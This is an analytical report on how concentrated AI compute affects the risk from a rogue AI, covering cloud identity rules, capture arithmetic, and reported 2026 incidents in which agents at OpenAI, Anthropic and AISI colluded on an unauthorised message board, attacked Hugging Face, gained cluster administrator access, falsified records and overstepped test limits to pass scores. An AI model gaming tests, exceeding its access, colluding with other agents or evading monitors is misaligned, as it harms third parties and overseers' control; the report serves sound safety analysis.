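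Goemans and colleagues think combining weak signals is the most promising approach. If software flagged suspicious requests and the same account's compute use jumped, the provider might be justified in reading a few specific records, unless it had already verified that the customer did this kind of work legitimately.

### Rules on identifying customers

A rogue AI would need an account to rent compute, so identity checks are an obvious safeguard. Banks must make such checks under "know your customer" rules, and the United States has been trying to introduce similar rules for cloud providers since 2021.

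In January 2021, President Trump signed an order directing the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers (Arnold & Porter, 2024). President Biden's October 2023 order on AI extended this requirement to foreign firms that resell American cloud services, and asked for reports when foreigners used these services to train large AI models. Under a rule the department proposed in January 2024, providers would have to run a formal identification programme and report transactions that could let a foreign person train a large model with potential for malicious use (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024).

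The rule appears to have stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, described it as not yet enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Biden's order was no longer in force by then.

Congress has since turned to the related problem of Chinese companies renting chips that American law forbids them to buy. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled chips. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the department did not treat cloud services as exports at the time, and the bill still needed the Senate's approval. In June 2026 two members of the House introduced a milder Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department,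 according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

None of these measures would do much against a rogue AI as they stand. They focus on foreigners, and an American developer's model would already be running in an American account. An AI that wanted a new account could use a stolen identity or a human helper, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that customers can fake much of the information that providers collect. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover domestic customers too. They also suggest that the few customers who want enough chips to train a frontier model should face checks like those banks make on high-risk clients, including reports on who really owns the company. Many small accounts under different names would still be hard to catch.

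### Two cut-offs in 2025

A cloud company can cut off services to a customer within weeks, but this depends on what it can see of the customer's activity. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft announced a review nine days later, and on 25 September it said it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

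The process took seven weeks and began with journalists rather than Microsoft's own monitoring. Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's content. It relied on its own business records, including financial documents and internal messages, which contained evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft was able to cut off selected services while leaving others running, but by the time it acted, according to the *Guardian*, the unit had already moved the data elsewhere.

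In the other case, a hacking group used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation, and banned accounts as it identified them.

Anthropic could move faster partly because it runs the model and could examine the attackers' requests. Even so, the attackers had got past the model's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to be security testers. A cloud company renting out the machines would normally not have seen those requests.

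Ten days would be a long time against an AI that could copy itself to other machines within hours. The bans also cut off the group's access to Claude but not to compute in general, so the group could still run a published model on chips rented from another company.

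## What happens to the balance if one large holder falls?

A rogue AI that disables a large compute holder weakens the defenders. If it takes over the holder's chips instead, it also strengthens itself, which shifts the balance far more. Whether a few large holders are safer than many small ones depends mostly on how much compute the AI needs to win.

The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody knows the chance that an AI could take over a cloud company, and 10% is a round figure chosen to keep the comparisons simple.

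### Loss and capture

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute. Defenders control 95, including 25 that belong to one large holder, and a rogue AI controls the other 5. In a loss, the defenders can no longer use the holder's 25 units, for example because the AI wrecks the data centres or locks everyone out of them. In a capture, the AI also gains them.

| Event | Defenders | Rogue AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
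| Nothing happens | 95 | 5 | 19 to 1 |
| Defenders lose one holder | 70 | 5 | 14 to 1 |
| The AI captures one holder | 70 | 30 | 2.3 to 1 |
| The AI captures two holders | 45 | 55 | 0.8 to 1 |

If *D* is the defenders' compute, *R* the rogue AI's and *h* the size of the holder, the ratios are:

after a loss: (*D* − *h*) ÷ *R*

after a capture: (*D* − *h*) ÷ (*R* + *h*)

The defenders lose about a quarter of their compute whether the holder is destroyed or captured, but capture also multiplies the AI's compute by six. To reduce the defenders' advantage from 19:1 to 2.3:1 by destruction alone, the AI would have to destroy 83 units.

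The size of the defenders' initial lead hardly matters if the AI can capture a holder with a quarter of the chips. If the AI started with 0.1 units (20,000 H100e in a world with 20 million), the defenders would lead by 999 to 1. Capturing the same 25-unit holder would cut that to about 3 to 1.

Defenders can sometimes stop the AI from using captured data centres by cutting their power. This would raise the ratio from 2.3 to 1 back up to 14 to 1, so on these numbers it would be worth giving up all 25 units. But the defenders would have to notice the capture in time, be willing to cut off every customer of that holder, and have a way to cut the power that didn't run through the systems the AI had taken over.

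### How much compute does a rogue AI need?

If defenders used all their compute against the AI, it would need to capture 45 units to draw level. It would need far fewer if most of that compute stayed on its ordinary work. If defenders could use only a third of their remaining compute against the AI, it would draw level by capturing 20 units, because it would then have 25 and a third of the defenders' remaining 75 is also 25. If they could use only a tenth, about 4 units would be enough.

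Military coups are a rough precedent. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is about people using AI to seize power, points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A rogue AI might likewise win with a small share of the world's chips if it confused its opponents or persuaded them that nothing was wrong.

The ratio may also change after the capture. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said that the ratios of power between AIs stay the same if they all grow exponentially, but that whoever is ahead pulls further ahead if growth is faster than exponential.

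Suppose each side's yearly growth in per cent equals the number of units it holds. Defenders with 70 units grow to 119 in a year and an AI with 30 grows to 39, so the defenders' lead widens from 2.3 to 1 to about 3 to 1. With 45 units against 55, the AI's lead would widen instead, so it matters a great deal which side has more than half. In a contest that lasted only weeks, neither side could add many chips, and growth would have to come from better software.

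### Few holders or many?

Now suppose that holders of equal size own all the compute, and that the rogue AI tries to capture each of them. Each attempt has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others. For simplicity, the AI starts with no compute.

The expected captured share is 10% however many holders there are. With one holder, the AI has a 10% chance of getting everything. With twenty, it can expect to capture two of them, and each has 5% of the compute. Spreading ownership changes how likely the very good and very bad outcomes are. The chance that exactly *k* of *n* holders fall is:

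P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(*n* − *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* holders out of *n*. With five holders, the AI gets more than half the compute if three or more fall. The chance of exactly three is 0.81%, of four 0.045% and of all five 0.001%, which adds up to about 0.86%. The same calculation for other thresholds gives:

| Share of compute the AI needs | One holder | Five holders | Twenty holders |
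|---|---|---|---|
| Any foothold (one holder falls) | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| At least 10% | 10% | 41% | 61% |
| At least 20% | 10% | 41% | 13% |
| At least 25% | 10% | 8.1% | 4.3% |
| More than half | 10% | 0.86% | 0.00007% |

If the AI needs a majority of the compute, concentration is much more dangerous. The risk is one in ten with a single holder and less than one in a million with twenty. But if a small foothold is enough, twenty holders give the AI twenty chances to get one, and it will probably succeed. Having five or twenty holders is safer than having one when the AI needs more than a fifth of the compute, and more dangerous when it needs a fifth or less.

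The Herfindahl index measures how much ownership affects this spread of outcomes. Let *H* be the index divided by 10,000, so that 1,250 becomes 0.125. If each holder falls independently with probability *p*, then:

standard deviation of the captured share = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) × *H*)

At *p* = 10%, this is 30 percentage points for one holder, 13 for five and 7 for twenty. Real ownership at the end of 2025 was about as concentrated as it would be with eight equal holders, which gives about 11 points.

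### Why spreading ownership may help less

The very low risk with twenty holders depends on the captures being independent. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a shared cause, such as a flaw in software that all the holders use, that gives the AI every holder at once. The chance that it captures a majority becomes:

1% + 99% × (the chance from independent captures)

The total risk is 10.9% with one holder, 1.8% with five and 1.0% with twenty. Going from one holder to five still cuts the risk to about a sixth, but going from five to twenty doesn't quite halve it, compared with a cut of about 12,000-fold when captures were independent. Adding more holders can't bring the risk below 1%. Making a shared failure less likely would then help much more. With twenty holders, cutting its chance to 0.1% would cut the total risk tenfold.

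A flaw shared by only the five hyperscalers would be enough to compromise most AI compute, since Epoch AI estimates that they hold 71% of it.

Capturing one holder may also make the others easier to capture. It gives the AI more copies of itself with which to attack the rest, and perhaps passwords or trusted connections to other companies. Suppose that if any holder falls, the AI gets a second attempt at each of the others, with a 30% chance of success each time. Its chance of ending up with a majority is then 17% with five holders and 7.5% with twenty, compared with 10% for a single holder. Five holders are now worse than one, because an early success is fairly likely and leads to others. The twenty-holder figure is probably too high, since capturing a twentieth of the compute would help the AI less than capturing a fifth.

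Small holders may also be easier to break into because they can afford less security, although a large cloud company is a more attractive target. In the model without shared causes or second attempts, one holder with a 10% chance of falling is as risky as five holders with a 25% chance each, or twenty with a chance of about 38% each.

The choice is more likely to be between several large holders and a larger number of smaller ones. If five large holders each have a 10% chance of falling, splitting the compute among twenty smaller ones makes the AI more likely to gain a majority only if each is more than about 27% likely to fall. Spreading ownership can therefore make a majority less likely even if the smaller holders are considerably less secure. At that threshold, though, the AI would capture more compute on average, about 27% of the total instead of 10%, and would almost certainly capture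 at least one holder.

### Critics of concentrated ownership

Many critics of concentration worry about breakdowns rather than a rogue AI. One example is *Computational Power and AI*, a 2023 report by Vipra and Myers West for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. They write that concentrated compute creates "single points of failure" that cause wide harm when systems break down. In the model, the expected loss is the same for any number of holders, so their argument holds only if harm grows faster than the size of the failure. That is plausible, since a small cloud's customers could move elsewhere after an outage, while no other company could take on a quarter of the world's AI work at short notice.

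Vipra and Myers West also argue that concentration encourages cloud companies to protect their position by releasing products before they are ready. If that is right, it could affect the model's 10%, because a company that releases AI systems hastily is more likely to release one that goes wrong. Counting holders doesn't account for this.

Schneier and Sanders (2026) are more concerned, though, about the economic and political power that compute gives its owners. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* calls the concentration of power and wealth in AI companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today". They see "more marketing than principled concern about safety" on both sides of the industry's debate about AI safety. They want states to regulate AI, tax AI compute, and support publicly controlled AI designed to serve the public.

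On their view, the 95 units in the first table may not belong to the defenders. Their argument would hold even if a rogue AI had no chance of capturing any company, so none of the probabilities above can refute it. It depends on whether one judges the companies to be legitimate. Someone who doubts their legitimacy may still want to know how a rogue AI would fare against the companies, but would be less reassured by a high ratio.

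Others want to spread compute much more widely. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that very few people control AI compute and that whoever controls the infrastructure decides what others can build on it. It was written by the builders of Gonka, a decentralised network that runs AI models, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Such a network would not depend on one company, but its members would presumably share some software, and a flaw in that software could make many of them fail at once. It might also be harder to shut a rogue AI out of a network with no central operator.

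### Decentralised defence

In a 2025 essay, Buterin makes a more direct case against relying on one powerful defender. He is responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, republished the essay with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), agreeing with some parts and rejecting others.

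Buterin argues that a powerful AI could subvert defences run from the top and turn them into weapons. In the arithmetic, turning them into weapons is the difference between a balance of 14 to 1 and one of 2.3 to 1. He also worries about building a single dominant AI and trusting it to stay aligned, because nobody else could defend against it if it went wrong. He would rather make the world harder to attack, or "armor the sheep", than "hunt down all the wolves".

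Buterin's proposals include cleaner indoor air, devices that detect infections early, software with far fewer flaws, and personal AI systems that warn people about manipulation. He estimates that several health measures together could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. In the model, his proposals raise the share of compute that an AI would need to win. This makes it more likely that the AI needs a majority, which is the case where spreading ownership helps most. He adds that even a partial defence might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose.

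His case therefore depends on defensive technology working and spreading quickly enough, and on having many defenders who wouldn't all fail together. He acknowledges the case would not hold if the AI could hack every country's defences at once or controlled all the local authorities responsible for security. He thinks it is more convincing if superhuman AI takes longer than the scenario assumes, and he favours slowing its development.

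Kokotajlo doubts that armour will always be feasible. He notes that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since they can't give everyone body armour all the time. He thinks weaker AIs might be allowed to be misaligned, but the most powerful ones must not be. He also fears that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson, another commenter, thinks a six-month lag could be acceptable because installing physical defences and taking over the world would both take years.

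That dispute is partly about whether units of compute are interchangeable. The model treats a chip running an old AI as equal to a chip running a new one. If Kokotajlo is right, a rogue AI with the best model could win with well under half of the compute, and it would matter most who held the chips running that model.

The most direct objection to spreading ownership came from a commenter, abramdemski, who argues that even hundreds or thousands of leading AI companies would all train their models with similar methods and data. If those methods produced misaligned AIs, one company's failure would be a bad sign about the others, and adding more companies or hardware would not make their failures independent.

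In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden goes further, saying that even AIs with completely different histories might all turn out misaligned and cooperate against humans. Davidson replies that one of them might do better by making a deal with people and exposing the rest. Several captured holders would add up to one large block of compute if Finnveden is right, but some of them might end up helping the defenders if Davidson is right.

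### When a small foothold is enough

The argument for few holders is strongest for technology where causing a disaster takes far fewer resources than preventing one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that spreading AI systems that are good at hacking or virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. A group that wants to spread a new disease, for example, may need only enough compute to design it.

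The relevant row of the table is then the one for any foothold, where twenty holders are almost nine times as risky as one. For twenty holders to be no riskier than one with a 10% chance of falling, each of the twenty could have only about a 0.5% chance, which means each would have to be about nineteen times as hard to capture as the single holder.

The warning from Hendrycks and colleagues supports having few holders only if those holders are trustworthy and hard to break into. It is also more about the spread of dangerous capabilities than about who owns chips. Twenty companies could own chips while only two ran a model that could design a disease, or one company could own all the chips and rent them to thousands of customers who ran whatever they liked. The warning is therefore a stronger reason to limit who can run the most dangerous models than to want one company to own a quarter of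 the world's compute.

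## Would a rogue AI most likely start inside the largest compute holders?

The comparison between few and many compute holders treated a rogue AI as an outsider that has to break into each company. An AI that a company already runs starts with chips, and may also have passwords and trusted connections that an outsider would have to steal.

The first AI capable of becoming a serious threat will probably start inside a large compute holder, meaning that it will run with permission on chips that a large company owns or rents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their best models, so unless someone steals them, those models can run only on machines operated by the developer or a partner cloud. This is less certain for later AIs, because other people will be able to run comparable models before long.

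### Why the strongest models are inside first

Developers often use a new model within the company before they release it, which is called internal deployment, and some models are never released. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that it had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, its strongest known model until then, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had no plans to release the new model. The risk report also raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

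Developers also run large numbers of agents at once. Agents are copies of a model that work through long tasks and can use tools such as a command line. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one set of hacking tests in July 2026. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic writes that by April its internal use of agents had reached a scale that traditional access controls and monitoring weren't built for.

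Many of these agents write code for the company, and some have had access to sensitive systems. One of Anthropic's remedies was to reduce the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, so some automated accounts evidently had such access before. An agent with that access could do more damage than the same model answering questions in a chat window.

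METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026 for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used them. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing (*Progress Report*, 2026). A minimal deployment might be a few hidden processes, which is far less than control of a data centre.

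Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, also treat the inside route as the nearer danger. They think an agent would need abilities that current systems haven't fully demonstrated to escape and gather resources, while an agent that an institution has legitimately deployed could go beyond its limits without any new abilities. They published this view in June 2026, weeks before the incidents that tested it.

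### How one could start elsewhere

Anyone with enough chips can run a model whose developer has published its weights. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that such open models, including DeepSeek's, were not too far behind the leaders in quality. After its own incident in July, OpenAI warned that many outside models, including open ones, would soon be about as capable as the models involved. A developer's lead may therefore last only until the next few open releases.

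Thieves could shorten it further. Anthropic says Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and a dishonest employee might also copy the weights. People can also gain access without stealing the weights. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected users, but others got in after a series of mistakes, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Those users were presumably still sending requests to a model on Anthropic's chips, so Anthropic could cut them off, which it couldn't do to someone who had the weights.

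An outside operator can also leave out the safeguards. When OpenAI repeated a hacking test with the software and standing instructions that surround ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Someone running a published model would have to build comparable protection and might not do so.

The remaining argument that a rogue AI would start outside the largest compute holders is that large developers monitor their models more closely. They do have more resources for monitoring. Before the July incident, OpenAI ran automated monitors on the written reasoning of many models in training and of most internal coding agents. Anthropic also monitored its internal coding agents. But neither company monitored all of its tests, and both had trouble during tests.

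### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well an AI can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. Some had tasks that may have been impossible and looked for ways to cheat.

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behaviour of its AI agents. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest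 were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

The agents ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They then gained full administrator access to a research cluster, a group of machines managed together, on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI says customer data and products were unaffected.

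The agents apparently wanted a passing score. They had read that a correct answer would count only if they reached it in the intended way, and they hoped Hugging Face held clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't make that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

The incident meets the first condition for a rogue AI, since nobody had authorised the attack. The second is harder to judge. OpenAI began stopping the tests once it understood what was happening, and nothing in either account suggests that the agents could have stopped it from doing so. But agents had been leaving each other messages since 12 May, during training. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, and the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that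 the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm.

OpenAI later found that its reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running them on these tests. This supports the view that large developers can detect a rogue AI, but also shows that monitors only help where developers run them.

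Anthropic disclosed smaller cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). During hacking exercises, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the internet open. In one case, a harmful software package that Claude published ran on 15 real systems. In another, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped.

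Anthropic first described these events as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, but changed its view after a longer study that added a fourth incident, from January. It now says the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and acted recklessly to finish their tasks. In each run, a single copy of Claude acted alone, and Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task. These cases show models doing unauthorised harm, but they do not show an attempt to escape control.

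The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar trouble in late July. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. It had begun three days earlier, on 25 July, according to a technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes. The paper also says the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

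The conditions were unusually permissive. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had switched off some of the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their models, and had deliberately given the agents internet access without telling them what was off limits there. About one run in twelve went wrong. An unscrupulous outside operator might run agents in a similar way, but these models came from two of the largest developers.

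The best public evidence on Google and Meta is METR's review, which documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Agents are therefore unlikely to misbehave only at the two companies that published long accounts of their own failures.

### Who finds and reports incidents

The known cases all involve large developers or organisations testing their models. This is weaker evidence for an inside start than it seems, because these organisations keep records of what their agents do, and some went back and searched those records. Similar cases elsewhere may have gone unnoticed.

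Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The earliest of the first three incidents had happened in April. Neither of the two victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar objected that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Anthropic's first check covered 141,006 test runs but missed a group of records, including the one from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about. A company that rents chips to run an open model may not keep such records, or may not publish what it finds in them.

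Anthropic's record would look better if it had searched less hard for incidents, so we can't use the number of known incidents to estimate what share of rogue AIs would start inside large developers. Bollinger and colleagues point out that much of the most revealing evidence, such as the logs of requests to a model, is private. Outsiders can see even less when someone runs a model entirely on their own machines.

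The tests can also make this behavior more likely. All the cases described above happened while models were attempting to break into something, often without their usual safeguards. Anthropic notes that such tests reward persistence and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. An AI might be much less likely to attack another company during ordinary work, such as editing a spreadsheet. On the other hand, OpenAI monitored much of its everyday internal use but not these tests, so an agent outside the tests might have been easier to catch.

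Even a thorough investigation may miss things. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the agent records the investigators examined. The falsifications they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but better ones would be designed to be harder to detect. The investigators also had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although other copies of the same model had joined the attack. They didn't catch the copies they used lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

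The evidence shows that agents inside large developers can take serious unauthorised actions for days or months before anyone responds. It remains unclear whether this is happening more often elsewhere.

### How much compute could one model reach?

A rogue AI that started outside the largest compute holders would usually have little compute at first, because most operators can afford far fewer chips than a frontier developer uses. One that started inside could have much more, depending on how many chips that developer's models occupy.

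At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e, about 11% of the 16 million running worldwide. If installation took two quarters, 12 million were running and OpenAI's share was 15%. Epoch AI guesses that including the copies of its models that Microsoft runs for its own customers would add about 25% to OpenAI's total, and at most 50%.

| Compute included | Million H100e | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
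|---|---|---|---|
| Half of OpenAI's compute, roughly its inference | 0.87 | 5% | 7% |
| All compute that OpenAI used | 1.74 | 11% | 15% |
| The same, plus Microsoft's copies at 25% | 2.18 | 14% | 18% |
| The same, plus Microsoft's copies at 50% | 2.61 | 16% | 22% |

The first row is the best upper estimate for one widely deployed model. The real figure would be lower because OpenAI was serving several models at once. To reach the figures in the other rows, a rogue AI would also have to take over research and training, or affect every model the company runs. OpenAI's compute and the world's have both grown a great deal since these estimates, and OpenAI's share has probably risen.

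If a rogue AI controlled all 1.74 million, everyone else would still have about eight times as much compute, but the other four frontier developers combined would have only about 2.5 times as much. If defenders could use only a tenth of the remaining world supply against the AI, they would have less compute than it did.

A model that runs on a chip doesn't control the chip. When someone sends ChatGPT a question, software written by OpenAI loads the weights, passes in the question and returns the answer. The model can't decide what the chip will calculate next, and operators can end the program without its cooperation. To control the machines, an AI would need the right to start and stop programs on them and to keep other people from doing so, which usually means access to the control plane, the cloud's management layer.

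An AI agent can use the compute its operator assigned to it for something else. OpenAI says its agents did this when they pooled work and computing power from separate test runs. They didn't need to seize any chips, because OpenAI was already supplying each agent's compute and didn't know that hundreds of them were working on the same attack.

This was probably a small amount of compute by OpenAI's standards. Running one copy of a large model may take a few dozen chips, so 1,200 separate copies might take about 36,000. If these were H100s, they would be about 2% of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. This estimate is likely too high, because one running copy can usually serve many agents at once.

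The attack also depended on OpenAI continuing to run the agents. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at the same time, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them. Activity fell sharply, although nobody at OpenAI had yet recognised the attack. More agents were able to use the board afterwards, and according to OpenAI's records, agents gained administrator access to the research cluster a week later.

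Control of that cluster is the most worrying result for this estimate. OpenAI says the cluster supported its virtual machine environments, the simulated computers on which agents carry out their tasks. It may not have included the chips that ran the models. How easily an agent could go from there to controlling a large block of AI compute depends on how well the company separates its systems. So 11% is a reasonable ceiling for what a failure at one developer could reach at first, but the July agents controlled far less.

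### Copies of one model on several clouds

Renting from several clouds protects a developer when one of them fails. OpenAI, for example, has also signed deals with Google and Amazon. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 500,000 H100e of Amazon's chips on one campus in Indiana. That was more than 40% of its total compute, and it also used Google's and Nvidia's chips elsewhere. An attack on Amazon might therefore leave much of Anthropic's compute untouched.

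Using several clouds does not protect against a fault in the model itself. Every copy has the same weights, so a request that makes one copy behave dangerously may do the same to a copy in another company's data centre. Suppose a developer divides its chips equally among four clouds, and each cloud has an independent 10% chance of being captured. The chance that all four are captured is 0.01%. If there is also a 1% chance that a fault in the model turns every copy against its operators, the chance of losing all the chips rises to about 1%.

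That calculation wrongly assumes that copies must all fail together. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack in one run, but when the company repeatedly restarted it from points in the record of that run, it kept attacking on most attempts. Copies with identical weights can act differently in the same situation because models usually choose their words partly at random. A developer that had seen only the original run would have thought the model safer than it was.

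With many copies, though, a developer should expect to see the bad behaviour somewhere. If each copy misbehaves independently with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* copies does so is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

At AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122, thirty similar runs would have a 92% chance of producing at least one unauthorised action. AISI used several models and unusually loose rules, so the rate for an ordinary deployment should be much lower. But a developer may run thousands of copies, and then even a small rate would be enough to make at least one unauthorised action likely.

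A copy that goes wrong alone may do little. The harder problem is stopping other copies from joining it, and differences in their instructions and safeguards could help. OpenAI's result for the ChatGPT setup suggests that a failure in a bare test might not spread to customers' copies. A cloud company that adds its own monitoring to the models it sells may catch something the developer's monitoring misses. But if a developer uses the same safeguards in every cloud, any flaws in them will be present in every cloud.

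### What the Hugging Face case shows about cooperation

The July incident is strong evidence that copies can cooperate without anyone telling them to. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined the attack. One agent did much of the organising and sent out about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to that agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, and Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single long-running agent could not.

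Sharing a model can't fully explain the cooperation, because copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work together on some tasks. Another developer's models might have learned the same habit, which makes cooperation between different models more plausible, although the two models here came from the same company.

Communication also mattered. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, but only about 1,200 used the board, so the vast majority never joined the group. Agents with unsolvable tasks were much more likely to find it, and 93% of the tasks discussed there came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. In early July, OpenAI unintentionally wiped an earlier board while repairing the service behind it. Agents set up another the day the service came back, so losing one channel didn't stop them for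 long.

The agents cooperated unevenly. They accidentally impersonated each other, overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to wait. One asked the others whether they objected to a risky step and gave them about 40 seconds to reply. Some refused to take part, calling the attack unethical, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. An AI company can't rely on such refusals, but they count against the idea that all copies of a model will automatically take the same side.

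All these agents worked for one developer and could reach the same internal service. They shared the narrow goal of passing the same test. The case therefore doesn't show that copies in separate companies' clouds would find each other, or keep cooperating towards a larger aim such as seizing compute. It does mean that a defender who finds one rogue copy should check the developer's other copies in every cloud, including those that have done nothing suspicious yet.

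## How much of a cloud can one failure or break-in reach?

Physical damage to a cloud usually stays in one place, whereas a software fault or a stolen credential can affect customers around the world within minutes. Cloud companies keep their buildings apart but manage them through shared systems, which decide what runs where and who may issue commands. Outages in those systems have interrupted service for hours, and break-ins have exposed email and databases. None of the cases below gave an intruder lasting control of many AI chips, though a flaw a researcher found in 2025 could have brought an attacker closer to it.

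### Regions, zones and tenants

A cloud company groups its data centres into regions, each serving one area such as London or northern Virginia. Amazon says its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had 39 regions in early 2026. A region normally contains several availability zones, which are separate data centres, or groups of them, with their own power and networks. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that zones back one another up after a local fire or power cut. Customers have to arrange their own copies elsewhere in case a whole region fails.

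Companies that may be rivals share hardware and software inside the data centres. The provider has to stop these customers, called tenants, from reading or disrupting each other's work. One method is to divide a physical server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. A frontier developer usually has its AI chips to itself, but it still shares services such as sign-in, storage and network management with other tenants.

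Some of these shared services separate tenants less strictly. Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which carries web traffic to cloud customers' applications, puts thousands of tenants on the same servers. Three Microsoft managers write in *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) that giving each tenant separate hardware or virtual machines would be impractical there.

### The control plane and the identity system

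The control plane receives every request to create, change or delete something in the cloud. It checks whether the customer is allowed to make the request, then passes it to the machines that do the work, called the data plane. BTW Media notes that existing programs can keep working through a short control-plane failure, but customers may then be unable to start new machines, change settings or move their work elsewhere.

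A single control plane normally serves all the zones in a region, so a fault in it can affect every zone even though the buildings have separate power. Some parts of the control plane span all regions. Google, for example, copies its quota rules, which limit how much each customer may use, to every region almost instantly so that customers can't get around them by switching regions. Customers of services like Front Door expect settings changes to take effect worldwide within 5 to 10 minutes, according to Tiwari and colleagues, and a faulty change can spread just as fast.

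The identity system checks who is making a request and what they may do. After someone signs in, it issues a token, a digitally signed pass that other services accept in place of a password. Programs need to prove their identity too, because services often have to fetch data from one another. If the identity system fails, other services can stop working even if nothing is wrong with them. An intruder who learns to forge tokens can pose as any user to any service that accepts those tokens.

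### Software failures since June 2025

| Incident | Duration | Reach | Machines already running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | About 3 hours, longer for some products | All regions and more than 70 cloud products | Kept running |
| AWS, northern Virginia, October 2025 | 14.5 hours | One region, plus some sign-in errors elsewhere | Kept running |
| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | 8 hours 20 minutes | Every application using the service, worldwide | Hard to reach from the internet |
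| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | 13 hours | One service in one region | Unaffected |
| Azure network gateways, September 2026 | 5 hours 45 minutes | 33 regions | Some lost their link to customers' own networks |

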